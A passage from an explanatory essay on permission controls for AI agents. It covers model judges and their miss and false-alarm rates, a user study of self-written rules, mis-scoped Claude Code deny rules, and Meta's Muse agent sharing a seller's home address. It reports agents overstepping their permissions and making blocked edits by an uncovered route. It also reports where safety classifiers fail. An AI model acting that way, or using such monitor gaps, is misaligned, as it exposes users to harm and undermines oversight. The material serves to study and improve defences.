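After the denial, the agent learns that the recipient didn't match the request and can go on to pay Bob. An auditor can check all 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible sets of answers, only eight of which lead to a permission. The specific denials come before both permissions, so these rules give the same results as deny-overrides would.

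These five questions would probably not prevent the message to Dana. Dana was at the meeting, so her address fits the request to send everyone the minutes, and the call would get the same labels as the payment to Bob. Ma and colleagues' design allows new questions. A developer could add "Has the user ruled out this recipient?" and a rule that denies the call if the answer is yes, but a model would still have to answer the question correctly.

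Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit with simulated attacks on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks. With the model Qwen3-235B, attacks succeeded in 26.5% of cases without a defence and in none with MetaPermit. But the agent also completed fewer user tasks with MetaPermit, falling from 62.4% to 50.1% overall and from 45.1% to 9.3% on AgentDyn's shopping tasks. On a smaller matched sample, the agent completed 29.3% of tasks under MetaPermit and 12.8% when the same model acted as an ordinary judge. Almost no attacks succeeded under either.

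Even with fixed rules, the verdict can vary because the model may label the same call differently each time. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 proposed calls 20 times, using the model MiniMax-M2.7. The full set of labels stayed the same in all 20 runs for only 6% of the calls. MetaPermit's verdict stayed the same for 42%, compared with 32% for the ordinary judge. MetaPermit allowed each of the other 29 calls in some runs and refused it in others.

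### Measured error rates

Anthropic and Kang et al. both report how often their judges miss violations. The false-alarm figures for PolicyGuard are calculated from its published block rates and counts.

| Judge | Test set | Violations missed | Other calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | |
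| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | |
| PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4 | 247 calls in airline tasks | 0 of 14 | 95 of 233 |
| PolicyGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 259 calls in airline tasks | 1 of 4 | 93 of 255 |
| PolicyGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 315 calls in airline tasks | 1 of 19 | 164 of 296 |

PolicyGuard's last column overstates the false alarms because Kang and colleagues labelled each call by its task. In the tasks behind that column, the agent was supposed to make some change, but a block could still be right if the agent had skipped a step such as asking for confirmation. There were also too few violations to estimate the miss rate precisely.

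PolicyGuard's effect on whole tasks is easier to interpret. It raised the share of airline tasks that succeeded in all four attempts from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the shop and telecom tasks, the gain with GPT 5.4 was only about one percentage point. Of the 88 telecom tasks that called for a refusal, the agent got eight right every time without the judge and nine with it.

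Auto mode's 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. A judge could similarly mistake the request to send the minutes to "everyone who was there" for permission to send them to Dana.

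Results on other test sets vary widely. In a later test by Anthropic, auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, while paid testers who saw the same commands blocked 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

Auto mode had a much higher miss rate on AmPermBench, an independent benchmark, according to Machine Heart's secondhand summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The benchmark's instructions were deliberately vague about what was permitted, and auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Some of the misses were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier, but auto mode still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that did. If the summary is accurate, auto mode is much better at recognising dangerous commands than at working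 out what a vague instruction allows.

### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 actions, and five of them break a rule. A judge that misses 20% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions will stop four of the five violations. It will also stop about ten of the 995 legitimate actions, so only four of its 14 blocks, or 29%, are correct.

More generally, let v be the share of actions that are violations, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of blocks that are correct is

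v(1 − m) / (v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f).

With auto mode's miss rate of 17% and false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the judge would stop 4.2 violations on average and block about four legitimate actions. With the first stage alone, which had a miss rate of 6.6% and a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, it would stop 4.7 violations on average but block about 85 legitimate actions. This explains why Anthropic added the second stage even though it lets more violations through.

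Ten false alarms may do little harm if the agent reads the reason for each block and finds another way to do its job. If each block instead sends the user a question, ten of the 14 questions are unnecessary, and the user may stop reading them carefully.

### When the agent and the judge make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that the judge misses the agent's real violations as often as it misses those in a test. But a judge meets a real violation only after the agent has already got something wrong, so the probability that a violation goes through is

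P(agent proposes it) × P(judge misses it, given that the agent proposed it).

If both models misread the rule in the same way, the second probability can be far higher than the judge's usual miss rate. Suppose three of the five violations are calendar invitations to Dana, and neither the agent nor the judge counts an invitation as "sending". The judge misses all three, plus 20% of the other two, so on average it stops 1.6 violations instead of four. Its miss rate is then 68%, and it still blocks about ten legitimate actions.

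Yu and colleagues had a model review the refused airline calls. It recognised three of the wrongly blocked cabin changes as errors but repeated the compiler's misreading in a fourth.

Auto mode's two miss rates may differ because the agent and the classifier, both Claude models, make some of the same mistakes. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions, which Claude had actually attempted, so that rate includes mistakes the two have in common. It missed only 5.7% of the synthetic attempts to send data out, which didn't come from an agent misjudging its authority. But the two sets also contain different kinds of action, so shared mistakes may not be the main reason for the gap.

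A separate judge can help even if it is the same model as the agent. Kang and colleagues had GPT 5.4 review its own proposed changes with the same policy and checklist that PolicyGuard uses, and 50% of the airline tasks succeeded in all four attempts. With a separate copy of GPT 5.4 as the judge, 58% did. A judge from another developer might further reduce the mistakes that the agent and judge share, but Kang and colleagues used the same model for both in all their main tests. Neither they nor Anthropic reports how often the agent and the judge go wrong on the same action for the same reason.

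### What a judge costs

A judge adds a model call to each action it checks. Yu and colleagues built their own version of the PolicyGuard judge and compared it with NOMOS, their compiled rules, on the airline tasks. The average simulation took 21.3 seconds with the compiled rules and 37.1 seconds with the judge, which is 74% longer. Over 250 simulations, the judge needed 347 model calls, while the compiled rules needed none and took about three microseconds per decision.

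The judge took extra time but brought no clear benefit, since the difference in task success between the two systems could easily be chance. When Yu and colleagues replaced the judge with a model running on their own hardware, 16% of the tasks succeeded in all five attempts, compared with 32% under the compiled rules. This matters to a company that doesn't want to send its mail to an outside provider for checking.

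### Letting the judge refuse but not permit

A harness that uses deny-overrides can treat the judge's refusals as extra denials. If the judge misses a violation, the user is no worse off than without a judge, and the judge cannot override the entry about Dana. In auto mode, the judge also replaces the user's approval, so it may miss a violation and allow an action that a careful user would have stopped.

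*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that applies fixed rules first. Only the cases they leave ambiguous go to a judge model, which can make the verdict stricter but not more lenient. This saves model calls, but if a rule generally allows outgoing mail, a message to Dana's private address would never reach the judge. For the judge to review such a message, the developer would have to class unfamiliar recipients as ambiguous.

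The harness also needs a rule for when the judge gives no usable answer. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of whether guard models respect authorisation, one model limited to four tokens per answer returned invalid labels for 67 of 160 inputs. MetaPermit refuses the call if it can't read the model's labels, and AgentTrust sends the action to a person if the judge is unreachable. A mail assistant could hold the message until the user has checked the address.

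## Do people protect themselves better when they write the rules?

A harness can leave a decision to the user when a model judge gives no usable answer, ask the user about every action, or let the user write rules in advance. A direct test found that writing rules protected people less well than deciding during a task. In theory, rules should protect them better, because the user can think a decision through once without a task waiting.

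### A simulated day with an assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent. The analysis covers 113 US adults, none of whom worked in software. They all supervised the same scripted day, in which an assistant sorted out an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The assistant took 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, were overreach.

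- In the first group, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- In the second, 44 people had help from a model, which had decided beforehand which actions to allow and which to pass to the participant. It allowed eight required actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. It blocked nothing itself.
- In the third, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

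| | Approved each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), which amounts to letting through about 1.4 more overreaching actions per person. The 14.5-point gap with model review is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

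Assignment to the groups was random at first, but Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Among the 94 participants recruited before that, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

With the weaker protection, people didn't clearly get more or less of the required work done. People who approved each action blocked 5.9% of the required actions, and those with model review blocked 3.1%. In the third group, "never" rules blocked 2.9% (11 of 385). Yan reports that completion was high in all three groups.

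### Most people chose "ask"

The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, and 114 of them were "ask". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. The table shows what happened to the overreaching actions under each kind of rule.

| Rule | Overreaching actions | Blocked | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 66 | 133 |
| Allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The "never" rules worked every time, but there were only 16 of them. Ten were for private information, where both of the day's actions were overreach. If all 35 people had chosen "never" for that category, the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach, about as much as the group with model review, without losing any required work. But people couldn't have known this when they wrote the rules, and "ask" may have seemed a sensible precaution.

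In the other three categories, "never" would also have blocked required actions. A ban on spending, for example, would have stopped the ride to the airport. Yan suggests that narrower rules, based on the recipient or the amount, might be easier to commit to. The rule about Dana is that narrow, so the study is weaker evidence about rules like it.

### What happens when the agent asks

The prompts described each action in the same words in all three groups, but people who had written rules approved more of the overreach.

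| Overreaching action | Approved each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
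| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Approving an overreaching action is sometimes reasonable. The user hadn't asked for a call to the airport, but many people would be glad of one. Even without that action, people with rules still approved 61% of the prompts about the other six actions, compared with 32% for people asked to approve each action.

The approval rates also compare slightly different groups of people, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. This can't fully explain the difference, since more overreach went ahead in the group with rules even after counting the automatic blocks.

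Fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups. The people who were asked to approve every action saw the most prompts but approved the smallest share of the overreach. Those who wrote rules spent slightly longer on each prompt, about nine seconds compared with eight. Writing rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but the study can't show why they approved more of the overreach.

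Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle several of these actions. In the group with rules, participants got 56 prompts about actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take on its own, and they approved 24. Some may have had good reasons, but a "never" rule would have held them to their earlier answer.

Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, and the groups' ratings of effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system didn't differ reliably either. People with the weakest protection therefore had no obvious sign that it was weaker. All the participants supervised a simulation that couldn't spend their money or read their messages, so they may have approved actions they would refuse in real life.

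"Ask" would be a poor substitute for the rule about Dana too. The assistant might ask, "Send the minutes to the five people who attended?" Dana's address would be one of five, and the user would be focused on sending the minutes. They had decided about Dana a week earlier, and the prompt would make them decide again with less attention.

### What a 93% approval rate means

People may also stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In its article on how it built auto mode, Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, but gave no sample size, period or method. In August 2026, it gave a newer figure of 97%.

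Users rarely refuse, but these figures don't measure whether they are careless. Suppose a user should refuse one prompt in 100. A user who decides every case correctly will approve 99%, and one who never reads the prompts will approve 100%. A user who approves 93% refuses seven in 100, but may still approve the dangerous one. We can't tell these users apart without knowing which requests were dangerous, and Anthropic accepts that most were probably routine.

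Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests they read some dialogs closely, although they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with paid testers is better evidence of fatigue, because each session included one command known to be dangerous. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, and Anthropic published the results in support of its own alternative to prompts. Still, one would expect a decline like this if people gradually stopped reading the prompts.

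Many users also write rules to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let commands skip its classifier.

### A valid rule for the wrong folder

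A user who does choose "never" still has to write the rule correctly. Suppose a developer keeps passwords in `~/shop/secrets` and wants to stop Claude Code from reading them. They add this to the deny list in their user settings, which apply to all their projects:

```
Read(/secrets/**)
```

In user settings, the rule protects `~/.claude/secrets`, which probably doesn't exist, although it looks as if it covers the project's `secrets` folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, a path with a single leading slash starts from a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. For user settings, that folder is `~/.claude`.

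| Rule | Settings file | Folder it protects |
|---|---|---|
| `Read(/secrets/**)` | User | `~/.claude/secrets` |
| `Read(/secrets/**)` | Project | `secrets` in the session's main working folder |
| `Read(~/shop/secrets/**)` | User | `~/shop/secrets` |

The third rule is the one the developer needs. Claude Code warns at startup about a deny rule for a tool it doesn't recognise, but here the tool name is right and only the folder is wrong. Each time the agent reads a file, Claude Code checks the rule, correctly finds that it doesn't match, and goes on to the other rules. The developer could easily see no errors and assume the passwords are safe.

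Laura Bell Main (2026), in *Claude Code deny rules*, describes a related mistake in a training project for secure software development. The project had two repositories, one for code and one for teaching material, and both contained a folder called `content`. To protect the folder in the code repository, that repository's settings included this deny rule:

```
Edit(./content/**)
```

A path that begins with `./` starts from the current folder, wherever the settings file is. The session began in the code repository, then moved to the other one. From then on, the rule blocked edits to the teaching material, which the agent was supposed to change, and no longer protected the folder in the code repository. A rule meant to keep the agent from reading a file of credentials had the same fault.

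Bell Main found the problem because the rule blocked her work. At first she mistook the refusals for a content-safety filter and told the agent to loosen the rule. Meanwhile, the agent had made some of the edits by a route the rule didn't cover. A possible simple fix was to change `./content/**` to `/content/**`, but that path depends on where the session starts. She decided to test it first by trying to edit the protected folder from the top of the repository, a subfolder and the other repository.

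A similar test would work for the passwords. The developer could put a harmless file in `~/shop/secrets` and ask the agent to read it.

### What "Allow Always" allowed

Permissions can also cover more than the user realises. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. The Los Angeles Times, in *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), reports that Muse agreed to sell a keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse told him "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the sale.

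According to the Guardian's reporting, summarised on the website Bot Mutiny in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), Muse offered Robb a choice between "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", and he picked the second. This let Muse answer all his future Marketplace messages using the information he had provided, including his pickup address. Robb thought Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer.

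Robb seems to have thought of answering messages, giving out his address and agreeing to a sale as three separate decisions. But the agent can do all three by sending a message, so one permission to send messages covered them. According to Mint, Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and said it would make the prompt clearer. If the permission worked as Meta intended, even perfect enforcement could have let the agent send a stranger to Robb's home.

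Muse told Robb that it had wrongly treated the pickup address and the automatic replies as permission to share the address. This explanation conflicts with Meta's account, but like the PocketOS agent's, it is weak evidence.

The broad permission did not cause every failure. For another item, Muse apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error. A minimum price is a prohibition that code could check if the agent had to enter each offer in a separate field.

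Robb also told the Guardian that he instructed Muse to stop giving out his address and then asked friends to test it. By his account, it gave the address to five of them. If "Allow Always" was still on, the software continued to allow the messages, so his instruction would work only if the model followed it.

### Confirming a proposed rule

There is a middle course between writing rules by hand and answering a prompt for every action. The user says, "Never email Dana." The system looks up Dana in the contacts and proposes an entry:

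```
deny any delivery where recipient in
  ["dana@rival.example", "dana@home.example"]
```

It then shows what the entry would have done to some of the past month's messages:

| Message | Result |
|---|---|
| Minutes emailed to Dana and four others | Blocked |
| Reply declining Dana's lunch invitation | Blocked |
| Calendar invitation to Dana's private address | Blocked |
| Price list emailed to sales@rival.example | Sent |

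The user might decide to let calendar invitations through, or notice the last line and add the sales address. The harness starts enforcing the entry once the user confirms it. A model can write the entry, but ordinary code should produce the examples by running the entry on real calls. Otherwise, the model's examples could match the intended rule but not the entry it wrote, which would hide the mistake from the user.

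Examples like these would have exposed some of the errors above. A list of the files protected by `Read(/secrets/**)` would have been empty or shown the wrong folder. Robb might have chosen differently if Muse had shown him a sample reply with his address in it. But examples would not have exposed the problem with Bell Main's rule, because it covered the right folder until the session moved.

Claude Code already does part of this for permissions. When it asks for permission to run a command, it can offer to stop asking about similar ones, and it shows the pattern it would save, such as `npm test *`. Anthropic says Claude Code makes this offer only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. But the user sees a pattern rather than examples, and the rule allows commands rather than prohibiting them.

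Yan recommends something close to the middle course but didn't test it. The interface would preview typical actions before the user chose a rule and suggest narrower rules based on repeated decisions. For instance, after the user approved one recipient several times, it could offer to allow that recipient and keep asking about new ones.

The closest test Yan describes is of Janus, a system whose assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. Its developers evaluated it with simulated users and found that a rule that suits one case may not suit a later one. Because the users were simulated, the test doesn't show whether real people would study the examples or confirm the proposed entry as readily as they approve other prompts.
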